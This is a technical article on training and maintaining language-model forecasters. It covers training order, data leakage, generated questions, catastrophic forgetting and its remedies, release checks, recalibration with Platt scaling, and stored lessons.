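Date order has a practical advantage when the model trains on each question only once. A developer can score the model's forecasts on each new batch before training on it, and so track progress on unseen questions without setting many aside. Levy used the last 128 questions of his single pass as a validation set in this way. In a shuffled run, these scores are less informative about how well the model will forecast the future, because it may already have trained on later events.

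Even training on questions in date order allows leakage through the weights, as in the earlier example of the minister who resigned. If the developer sorts by resolution date, the model trains on questions that resolved in April and May before it reaches one that was asked in March and resolved in June. The problem is small for questions that resolve within days but serious for those that take months.

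Date order also gives recent questions more influence, since later updates can overwrite earlier ones. This resembles a training window in which each question's weight fades gradually with age. In the yes-rate example, fading weights do exactly as well as a sharp window if they halve every 5 days for the fast drift or every 25 days for the slow one. In real training, the fading depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Many developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, so in a date-ordered run the newest questions would change the model least, losing some of the extra influence that date order is meant to give them.

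### Repeated passes

Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, which avoided the overfitting that comes from memorising outcomes. Suppose ten bills each have a 30% chance of passing by a deadline, and three pass. If the model sees each bill once, the updates roughly average out to a forecast of 30%. If it sees them many times, it may recognise each bill by name and answer 100% for the three that passed and 0% for the others. Its Brier score on the training questions then falls to zero. But if it becomes equally confident about new bills without knowing which will pass, answering 100% for a random 30% of them and 0% for the rest, its expected Brier score is 0.42, compared with 0.21 if it answered 30% every time.

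Turtel and colleagues published no scores for repeated passes, but other projects have made repeated passes without an obvious collapse. Thinking Machines' training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, makes two passes over 1,024 prediction-market questions. The table shows the Brier scores of two models on 256 later questions.

| Updates completed | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
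| 32 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| 64 (end of first pass) | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| 96 | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| 128 (end of second pass) | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Most of the improvement came in the first pass. The second lowered the two models' final scores by only 0.003 and 0.006, which is within the noise for 256 questions, and both models did worse halfway through it. The recipe uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. This may limit memorisation. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their much larger set, and their model still improved on later questions.

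These results suggest that a few passes can be safe, but they don't show what determines the limit, because the projects differ in the number of questions, the learning rate and the format of the answers. A developer can check for memorisation by comparing scores on training questions with scores on later ones. If training scores keep improving while the later scores stay flat or worsen, the model is probably memorising outcomes with each further pass.

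A single pass can also repeat outcomes if the training set contains several versions of one question. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with reinforcement learning, turns 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks with different prediction dates, so one pass exposes the model to each event's outcome about four times on average. The varied dates may teach it how forecasts should change as a deadline approaches, but the set contains far fewer than 3,965 independent outcomes. *Forecasting with RL* avoids this repetition by using only the earliest available version of each question, the one with the least information.

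### Shuffled order

Chandak and colleagues drew short-answer questions from about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and kept only the questions that resolved after January 1, 2024. They trained on them in shuffled order, followed by 2,000 shuffled yes/no questions from Metaculus. The final model answered about a third of the test questions correctly and had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

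Chandak and colleagues report that batching the formats separately was crucial for good performance on yes/no questions. In a fully shuffled set, a batch of 256 would contain fewer than ten of these questions on average. Separate batches may have helped partly because the yes/no questions came last in training, so no later updates could overwrite what the model learned from them.

The researchers also found that rewarding only correct answers produced badly calibrated probabilities. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess at low confidence earned very little. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced that share to about 4% and improved accuracy.

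The quality of the questions had a larger effect than their number. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, probably because many of them gave away the answer. Training on 30,000 questions improved the forecasts after another model edited out these hints. Training on 10,000 questions that passed every filter improved them more, but these all came from Forbes, so the source may have contributed.

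#### Has anyone isolated the effect of order?

Chandak and colleagues compared training in order of resolution date with training in random order and found no notable difference. However, they give no figures, and they made such design decisions on a validation set of only 207 questions. At an accuracy of one third, the standard error on that set is about three percentage points, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Their listed settings also reduce the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. If the comparison used those settings, the newest questions had little influence in the date-ordered run. Turtel and colleagues don't report a run in random order.

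The evidence therefore doesn't clearly favour either order. A better experiment would compare three runs, one in date order, one shuffled and one in reverse date order, using the same questions, saved prompts, number of updates and constant learning rate. If giving recent questions more influence improves forecasts, the date-ordered model should do best and the reversed model worst, with the largest gap on questions asked soon after training ends. Under the earlier assumption about score differences, detecting a Brier score gap of 0.005 would take about 1,600 independent test questions. The developer would also need several runs per order to separate the effect of order from random variation in training.

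Until someone runs such a test, date order is a sensible default for rolling retraining because questions arrive in that order and each new batch can be used to test the model before it is trained on. A developer who starts with a large archive has less reason to avoid shuffling, as long as the test questions come later than the training questions.

### Keeping later test questions separate

Whatever the training order, a fair test requires dropping training questions that resolve on or after the first test prediction date. In Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label*, the training predictions date from July 2024 to January 30, 2025, and the test predictions begin on February 1. The questions resolve days to several weeks after the predictions, so some training outcomes arrived after the test had begun. If every question resolved three weeks after its prediction, about a tenth of the training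 questions would resolve in the test period.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* has a larger overlap between its training and test periods. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 generated questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0. A training question from September 2025 may come with research that describes what happened in May, during the test period. GRPO trains on the model's own reasoning, which may repeat those facts, although it doesn't train the model to reproduce the prompt. The post reports no check for this. Mantic preferred the older tournament because questions in a later one separated strong and weak forecasters less well.

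Related questions can also reveal each other's answers. In *Forecasting with RL*, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three questions, one for each team winning and one for a draw. If the developer trained on one and tested on another, the model could use the known result. Thinking Machines therefore keeps all questions about an event on the same side of the cutoff and drops events that were open across it, which removed 49 of 869 events. The loss is greater for questions that take longer to resolve. If one event opens each day and lasts 90 days, about 90 events are open at any cutoff, or a quarter of a year's supply. A developer who retrains every month can still train on the dropped events after they close.

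### Filling recent windows with generated questions

Automatic question writing can supply more recent questions than prediction markets do. In *Future-as-Label*, a pipeline uses only news published up to a chosen date to write yes/no questions about later events. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads later sources and records the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues got 5,120 training questions this way from seven months of news. The 27% improvement on Metaculus questions mentioned earlier was a fall in the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 generated questions, the score fell from 0.243 to 0.198, though some of this gain may come from learning how often the answer is yes.

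The developer can also choose how soon generated questions resolve. Chai and colleagues drew on about 800 web sources for questions that resolve within three to seven days, so the training set can already include questions from most of a recent month. As the previous section explained, questions that resolve this quickly may not teach a model to forecast slow events.

In the earlier calculation, increasing the supply from 300 to 3,000 questions a week shortens the best window to about 1 week with fast drift and 5 weeks with slow drift. The typical error falls from 1.9 to 0.9 points with fast drift and from 0.9 to 0.4 points with slow drift. This assumes that the generated questions have the same yes-rate as the questions the developer wants to forecast. If their yes-rate is five points higher, the estimate will be five points too high, however many questions are generated. The developer should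 therefore estimate rates from the target questions, even if most of the training questions are generated.

#### Events that made the news

Writing questions from articles that report the outcomes can distort the yes-rate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that newspapers rarely report that an event failed to occur, so these questions favour things that happened. The wording can also give away the answer. In the same study, a classifier that read only the question and its options got 55% of four-option news questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Human-written questions had weaker clues, with accuracy of 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold on balanced sets, where guessing gets 50%.

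Writing questions before the outcome is known, as in *Future-as-Label*, avoids much of this, but the pipeline drops questions that it can't resolve with high confidence. There is usually a clear report when an event happens but may be none when it doesn't, so too many of the remaining questions could still resolve yes. A developer can check whether the wording gives away the outcome by training a simple classifier on the question text alone. If it predicts the outcomes of generated questions much better than those of human-written ones, the generated questions need rewriting.

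#### Correlated questions and uneven topics

Many generated questions may depend on the same event, especially when several newspapers cover it. Chandak and colleagues kept at most one question per article, but that doesn't remove duplicates from different articles. It would help to group questions by event before sampling, and to count events as well as questions when judging the size of a window.

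Generated question sets also reflect the topics their sources cover. Forbes supplied 44% of the articles in that study and the Hindustan Times 32%, and nearly 45% of the answers were people's names. If a developer wants forecasts about elections or economic indicators, much of such a training set may be of little use. One remedy is to sample evenly across topics, as FutureWorld does. Another is to weight the questions, which wastes some data. If 800 of 1,000 questions concern business and 200 concern politics, giving the two topics equal shares requires a weight of 0.625 for each business question and 2.5 for each politics question. The effective sample size then falls from 1,000 to about 640.

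#### Wrong outcomes and wrong dates

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear and verifiable and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. If the other 5% are random reversals, an event with a true chance of p is recorded as a yes with probability 0.05 + 0.9p, so a true yes-rate of 20% appears as 23%. A model trained on those records would learn to forecast 6.8% for an event with a 2% chance and 93.2% for one with a 98% chance. More questions wouldn't correct this, so the developer needs to check a sample by hand or compare two independent resolvers.

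Wrong dates are probably more common than wrong outcomes because newspapers often report events late. When Chandak and colleagues used a search model to check the dates of their initial test questions, about 30% were off by more than a month. They corrected the test set but not the training set, because checking every training question would have been too expensive. The prompts include articles published up to one month before the recorded resolution date. If the event happened two months before that date, those articles may state the answer, and training will reward the model for finding it. Such errors also misplace questions in a date-ordered run, and many questions in a two-week window could be older than their recorded dates. A developer who can't check every date should start with the most recent window, where a month's error matters most.

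## Updating the model without losing earlier abilities

Every update changes weights that the model uses for every task, but the reward depends only on the questions in that update. Training on a month of trade questions can therefore make the model worse at forecasting elections or at arithmetic. This loss of earlier abilities through training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, describe the effect of one small update with a line of calculus. Let g_new be the direction of weight change that improves the score on the new questions fastest, and let g_old be the same for an older ability. A step of size η along g_new changes the old score by about

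η × (g_new · g_old).

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_new = (2, 1) and g_old = (1, −3). The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step of 0.01 along g_new raises the new score by about 0.05 and lowers the old one by about 0.01. If the dot product were positive, the same step would have raised both scores.

### What a forecaster can lose

Several abilities are at risk in a forecaster that trains mostly on recent questions:

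- Calibration on rare events can suffer by chance. If an update includes 100 independent questions that each have a 1% chance of a yes, there is a 37% chance that all resolve no, and every reward then favours lower forecasts.
- Topics that are absent from recent questions get no reward, so nothing corrects the model if its forecasts on them drift.
- Training on yes/no questions can weaken other answer formats. One FutureWorld model got worse at questions with 5–26 options, though the test was very small.
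- Search habits can narrow. Next-day questions reward looking up the latest price or weather forecast, but not reading a treaty or a court calendar.
- General reasoning can decline, including arithmetic, coding and following instructions.

However, a model should discard some of what it has learned. Once the government in the earlier example has lost its majority, the model should lower its forecasts for on-time votes from 90% to 50%. Forgetting is harmful when what the model learned still applies. For example, a model that has learned to check whether a candidate is still on the ballot might stop checking after six months without election questions, which would make its election forecasts worse.

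Scores on old questions can't distinguish these cases. Lowering the forecast from 90% to 50% worsens the expected Brier score on the old votes from 0.09 to 0.25, but improves it on current votes from 0.41 to 0.25. A developer can tell the difference by running the previous and updated models on the same new questions. If the previous model does better, the update has probably removed something useful. Ideally, the model would learn what changed and still forecast 90% when the articles in the prompt describe a secure majority.

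### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Reinforcement learning usually damages earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

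They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping the benchmark scores. The benchmark scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. Supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off on chemistry, so increasing model size alone didn't remove it.

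Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's output probabilities. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and trained models, averaged over prompts from the new task. For one prompt it is

Σ p_old(y) × ln[p_old(y) ÷ p_new(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. If a model used to give two answers 50% each and now gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If it now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

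The researchers tested this measure on a small image-recognition network, with about 500 runs for each training method. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting under both methods, whereas measures of weight change explained 34–58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

The image task shows why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image. For such an image, the network might start with 50% on the answer 4, 20% on 2 and 30% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so in the ideal case they keep their proportions and grow to 71% and 29%. If every supervised label is 2, training moves all the probability to 2. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing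 probabilities, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore depends on which answers are used in training, and reinforcement learning gains it by using the model's own answers.

#### Limits of the finding

KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each combination of model and task had only six runs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, but in its simplified mathematical model, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting if the starting model's output distribution has a single peak. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a different reason for forgetting under supervised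 fine-tuning. In its simple classifier, fitting the style of the example answers shifts previously learned decisions, even if every example is correct.

The proof in *RL's Razor* covers rewards of 0 or 1, not the Brier score used in forecasting. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not study online training on rollouts from an older version of the model, which happens in live training when an outcome arrives 90 days after the forecast. A forecaster that learns from old rollouts may lose some of the protection against forgetting.

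### Training on several tasks in a row

A forecaster goes through many updates, so experiments that train a model on several tasks in sequence are more relevant than those that train it on one. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in a text game and then on an online-shopping simulator. Training on shopping with GRPO barely changed its success rate on the household tasks (74.4% to 74.2%), but supervised fine-tuning on shopping lowered it to 69.3%. In the reverse order, the success rate on shopping went from 64.3% to 65.0% with GRPO and fell to 29.4% with supervised fine-tuning. In a three-task sequence, training on a science game with GRPO lowered success rates by 2.5 points on household tasks and 1.1 points on shopping.

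Fu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web, which is closer to what a forecaster does. Reinforcement learning lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 5.1 points and raised its score on the 2025 AIME by 5.2. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so these results give no clear sign of a loss.

The paper's own method adds a supervised example whenever all eight rollouts on a task fail. It generally kept more of the earlier abilities than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't transfer easily to forecasting. If all eight rollouts correctly give an event a 10% chance, the event will still happen one time in ten. All eight would then look like failures, and the added example would teach the model to be confident that such events will happen.

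#### A less favourable result

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, in that order. They chose recent datasets because models may have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make the related abilities easier to keep.

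In *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) later found leaked answers in the data, corrected them and repeated the experiment. The table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The last two methods are explained below.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
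|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.4% | 46.3% |
| GRPO | 62.5% | 50.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| GSPO | 73.5% | 56.6% |
| Protected weights | 70.8% | 61.6% |
| GSPO with replay | 72.3% | 69.4% |

GRPO and GSPO forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but still lost 12 and 17 points. General abilities also declined, with the average score on 11 outside benchmarks falling from 57.3% before training to 50.5% with GRPO and 52.2% with GSPO. Single abilities can decline more than the average. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO finished with 3% accuracy on navigation, compared with 95% when later training included older tasks.

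#### Related tasks

In *Beyond Forgetting*, by contrast, later training lowered performance on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average. Luo, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five sequences of related tasks, such as ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, with 30 stages in all. They argue that the tasks share reasoning skills, so training on one often helps another. In the algorithmic sequence, 82% of task pairs had gradients with a positive dot product. Even so, the models performed only 88% as well as models trained on all the tasks together. Most of the gap came from learning new tasks less well rather than from forgetting old ones.

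Forecasting topics may behave like these related tasks, because every topic requires the model to weigh evidence and report a probability. Coding, numeric answers and other abilities the training questions don't cover may behave more like the diverse tasks in *RL Forgets!*. Training a model to answer without written reasoning may also increase forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the reasoning nearly doubled GRPO's forgetting on object detection, from 6.7 to 13.1 points.

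None of the forecasting studies discussed here measured forgetting over many months of updates. FutureWorld's training lasted eight days, and most of the other studies used a single training run. How much ability a model would lose over a year of rolling retraining is therefore unknown, and the evidence for the protections below comes from other tasks.

### A penalty for moving away from a reference model

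The developer can keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and train the current model to maximize

reward − β × KL divergence from the reference.

For each rollout, the system compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the text and subtracts the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference but slows its adaptation. Running the reference model also requires extra computation.

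The developer can keep the same reference through all updates or reset it to the latest model before each one. The earlier example of government votes can illustrate the difference, with a squared difference replacing KL divergence to keep the arithmetic simple. Each update runs until the model's forecast best balances matching the new 50% frequency against staying close to the reference, with equal weight on each.

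| After update | Forecast with the reference fixed at 90% | Forecast with the reference reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 52.5% |

The fixed reference keeps the forecast at 70% no matter how many updates follow, which adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. With resets, the forecast soon approaches 50%.

Resetting the reference model each month also lets unwanted changes add up. Suppose the model starts with the right forecast of 50% on another topic, and each monthly update lowers it by two percentage points. The first update produces a KL divergence of only 0.0008 from the month before. After 12 updates the forecast is 26%, and its divergence from the original is 0.13, more than 160 times as large. Small KL divergences grow roughly with the square of the change in the forecast, so a limit on each update does little to limit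 the total.

#### What the penalty covers

Standard training calculates the penalty only on current questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that these are the wrong questions to measure it on, because forgetting happens when outputs change on earlier tasks. If no current questions concern elections, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in election forecasts, even with a fixed reference.

The results are mixed. In the table above, the penalty cut the accuracy GRPO reached on new tasks from 62.5% to 36.5% but preserved more general ability, with an average of 55.4% on the outside benchmarks compared with 50.5% without it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the penalty improved both new learning and final accuracy. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a penalty that reset before each task added 5.4 points to final performance by improving retention but subtracted 5.0 points by weakening learning.

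A sensible compromise would be to use a reset reference on new forecasting questions and a fixed one on tasks where the model's behavior should not change, such as arithmetic and answer formatting. None of these studies tests that combination on a forecaster.

#### Protecting particular weights

Luo, Wang and colleagues proposed another kind of penalty, which needs no older data. After each task, they mark the weights that moved most and penalize later changes to them. They penalize the absolute size of each change instead of its square, because squaring makes the penalty on many small changes too weak. If 100 weights each move by 0.01, the absolute changes total 1 and the squared changes total 0.01. In their experiment, replacing the absolute penalty with a squared one lowered final accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%.

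This method scored 11.4 points higher than GSPO on the original data and 5.0 points higher on the corrected data, although the developers of a competing method ran the second test. The method also reduced accuracy on newly learned tasks by 2.7 points. That loss could be larger for a forecaster if the protected weights also encode outdated beliefs.

### Replay

Replay mixes older questions into later updates. The developer stores the prompts, adds some to each batch, generates new rollouts with the current model and rewards those along with the rest. In the two-weight example, an equal mix of old and new questions gives the direction (1.5, −1). A step of 0.01 then improves the old score by 0.045 and the new one by 0.02. Replay slows learning on the new questions, whose score would have risen by 0.05 without it.

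The replay system of Luo, Gao and colleagues kept 80 prompts from each earlier task and used them for 4 to 8 of the 32 prompts in a batch, with a small KL penalty on those prompts only. Final accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 56.6% for GSPO alone, while accuracy on newly learned tasks was only 1.2 points lower. The system chose prompts on which correct answers had become more likely and incorrect ones less likely during training. Choosing at random from the same pool still gave 66.6%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the selection rule.

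For replay, the current model should generate new rollouts instead of reusing stored ones. In the algorithmic sequence of Luo, Zhang and colleagues, final accuracy was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with old rollouts, and 63.3% with new ones. To generate new rollouts, a forecaster that searches needs the saved search results or news collection described earlier.

#### Replaying forecasts

Like repeated passes, replay can teach the model the outcomes of particular questions instead of probabilities. If a developer stores 80 old questions and replays eight in each daily update, the model sees each one about 36 times a year. Avoiding repeats for a year would take 2,920 stored questions.

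Replay can also restore beliefs that the model should discard. Old questions about the government's votes would push forecasts back towards 90% unless their prompts made clear that the government still had its majority. The developer should keep the original dates and articles with every replayed question, and remove questions whose prompts don't mention the conditions that have since changed. To preserve general abilities, it is safer to replay mathematics and coding problems, because their answers don't go out of date.

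Another option is to train on text generated by the original model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that this is equivalent, on average, to penalizing KL divergence from that model. The method needs no stored questions or outcomes, but like a fixed reference, it preserves outdated beliefs.

### Adapters and averaged weights

With a low-rank adapter, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer can remove the adapter to recover the original model exactly.

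The adapter can still change any of the model's answers while it is in use. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard low-rank adapters. Adding replay and a weak KL penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing what the model learned. A penalty ten times stronger nearly eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning.

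Adapters also give uneven results on the corrected data of Luo, Gao and colleagues. In supervised training of the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models, adapters raised final accuracy by 10 and 19 points, respectively, compared with training all the weights. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they made no difference to final accuracy and reduced accuracy on newly learned tasks from 66.4% to 51.9%. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot models trained on one task after another, but only when several conditions were all met, including the use of a large pretrained model.

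A developer could train a separate adapter for each topic, so that an update on sport doesn't change forecasts about elections. Training on one topic could then no longer help with the others, and the system would have to choose an adapter for every question. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise, with a component shared by similar tasks and a small private one for each task. The method learns corrections to the model's internal activations instead of changing its weights.

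Weight averaging happens after training. The developer combines the old and new models weight by weight:

released weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight.

With α at 0.5, each update keeps half of the change. The choice of old model matters in the same way as the choice of reference. Suppose a weight should move from 0 to 1, and each training run brings it to 1. Averaging with the previous release gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three updates, while averaging with the original model every time leaves the weight at 0.5. A model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so an average can perform worse than either model and needs testing before use. The sequential-training experiments above did not test weight averaging.

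### A check before release

Whichever protection developers choose, they should use a fixed set of tests to decide whether an updated model replaces the current one. The set should contain general tasks and older resolved questions with their saved articles, all kept out of training and replay. The limits below are illustrative.

| Test | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| 1,600 older questions | Brier score worse than the current release by more than 0.005 |
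| 400 questions for each main topic and format | Brier score worse by more than 0.010 |
| 1,000 questions on rare events | Average forecast less than half the observed frequency |
| 500 mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks | Accuracy lower by more than 4 percentage points |
| 200 questions that require a search | More than 2% of rollouts lack a search or a valid probability |

Under the earlier assumption that score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the first two limits each equal two standard errors. With 1,600 independent questions, the check would block an update that truly worsened the score by 0.010 about 98% of the time. A harmless update would fail any one limit about 2% of the time, but with ten independent groups it would fail at least one about 21% of the time. The developer can hold back a second set of questions to retest any group that fails.

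The developer should test forecasts of rare events separately because errors on them barely change the Brier score. Lowering a forecast from a correct 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, but adds 0.014 to the expected logarithmic penalty. The developer should also count the general tasks that the model used to solve and now fails, because average accuracy stays the same if an update loses 50 problems and gains 50 others. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that models can stop solving problems they had already solved, even within a single reinforcement-learning run.

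Developers should compare each update with a fixed earlier release as well as the current one. If they compare it only with the current release, 12 updates that each worsen the Brier score by 0.004 would all pass the limit for a single update, and the score would worsen by 0.048 in total. A second limit, such as 0.010 relative to the fixed release, would stop the third of these updates.

The older questions can make the updated model look worse or better than it is. A model that has correctly adapted to the government's missed votes may fail on votes from before the change, so the developer should compare both versions on new questions before blocking the update. If the updated model does better on those, the old questions need replacing. Leakage through the weights can instead raise the updated model's score enough to hide a loss of skill. Adding recently resolved questions every quarter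 and scoring both models on them reduces this risk.

When an update fails, the current release stays in service. The developer can repeat the update from that release with more replay, a stronger penalty or fewer training steps, and run the whole check again.

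## Choosing between further training, recalibration and a newer base model

When a forecaster's scores worsen, the developer has five main options, which the table lists roughly from least to most expensive. If the scores worsened only because the questions became harder, the developer may not need any of them.

| Option | What it can repair | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the retrieved information | Missing or outdated news, a failing search service | Poor use of the evidence |
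| Refit a small correction to the probabilities | A changed yes-rate, overconfidence, excessive caution | The order of forecasts on similar questions |
| Store lessons in memory or the prompt | A particular source or indicator that has become unreliable | Weaknesses that written instructions don't reach |
| Continue training | Changes in what evidence means across many questions, new topics and formats | Most gaps in background knowledge |
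| Retrain from a newer base model | Outdated background knowledge, limited general ability | Faults in the search or the questions |

It usually makes sense to check first for the problems that are easiest to fix. A broken search tool and an ageing model can cause the same fall in scores, but the search tool is much easier to replace.

### Refreshing the information

The choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) searched for information on 150 open prediction-market questions every two days with four commercial services, then later gave the saved results to four language models. Switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread across models. When models trailed the market price by a wide margin, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading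 did. The 0.043 is the largest of several differences, so a typical switch probably matters less, and it was measured on 144 questions from a single fortnight.

A developer should compare search services on questions that haven't resolved yet, because in a backtest the service that leaks the most answers could look like the best. When Tao and colleagues repeated their queries after the markets had settled, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters.

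### Refitting the probabilities

If the model has the right information but its probabilities don't match observed frequencies, a correction with two numbers may be enough. The method, called Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of a forecast, ln[p/(1 − p)]:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b.

The slope a pushes forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and pulls them toward 50% if it is below 1. The intercept b moves all forecasts up or down. The earlier correction for a new yes-rate uses a slope of 1, and its intercept is −0.77 when the yes-rate falls from 0.35 to 0.20.

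The developer chooses the a and b that give the best average logarithmic score on recent resolved forecasts. In the first section's example, 15% of the questions forecast at 10% resolved yes, and 45% of those forecast at 60%. Converting these four percentages to log-odds gives two equations:

- −2.197a + b = −1.735
- 0.405a + b = −0.201

The solution is a = 0.589 and b = −0.440. If the model then forecasts 80% on a new question, the log-odds are 1.386. The corrected value is 0.589 × 1.386 − 0.440 = 0.377, which is a probability of 59%. (With more than two different forecasts, the fitted line would pass near the observed frequencies instead of exactly through them.)

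On the original 100 questions, this correction is the relabelling from the first section, which improved calibration but not discrimination. No correction with a positive slope can improve discrimination, because the forecasts stay in the same order. If the model gives 60% to both a bill that will pass and one that won't, the correction changes both forecasts to 45%.

Correcting each topic separately can improve discrimination between topics. Suppose a model forecasts 30% for every question in a set split equally between elections and treaties, and half of the election questions resolve yes but only a tenth of the treaty questions do. Fitting a separate intercept for each topic would change the forecasts to 50% and 10% and lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, but all election questions would still get the same forecast.

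#### Using the model's own recent forecasts

The right slope differs between forecasters. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that Platt scaling worked best of the corrections it compared, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a slope of √3 (about 1.73), taken from earlier work, to a different system and worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That slope raises a forecast of 80% to 92%, whereas the fitted correction above lowers it to 59%.

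Recalibration is also imprecise when it is fitted on few questions. With 100 questions, the slope of 0.589 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value could be almost 1. A topic with few outcomes should therefore combine its own fit with the fit to all topics. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which recalibrates outside forecasts in date order, gives the fit for a group with n outcomes a weight of n/(n + 50) and the overall fit the remainder. The group's own fit gets a third of the weight with 25 outcomes and 80% with 200. A more flexible curve gave almost the same Brier score in that paper (0.0756 compared with 0.0757).

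*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) recalibrates forecasts with one slope and intercept for all questions, plus an offset for each question source. It warns that its calibration results may be optimistic, because the fitting data could include forecasts made on other dates for the same question as a held-out forecast. A developer can avoid this by keeping all forecasts on a question on the same side of the split. The developer should also fit only on questions whose scheduled close dates have passed, so that questions that resolve yes early don't raise the intercept.

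Some learned calibrators also improve discrimination. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trained one on outcomes and human forecasts, and the calibrator raised the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 72.3% to 74.2%. A calibrator that reorders forecasts is in effect a second forecasting model, which the developer also has to keep up to date.

### Storing lessons

A stored lesson is a written note that the model reads along with the question. For the government that lost its majority, the lesson might be "since March, only half of scheduled votes have taken place on time". The lesson corrects forecasts about the votes without changing the model's weights, and the developer can delete it if the government regains its majority.

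Developers can mistake chance for a lesson. An official calendar that is right 90% of the time still has about a 7% chance of being wrong in at least three of ten cases. A developer who watches 20 such sources has a 77% chance of seeing at least one do this badly. Each lesson should therefore include the number of cases behind it and a review date. In a backtest, the model should see only lessons written before the prediction date.

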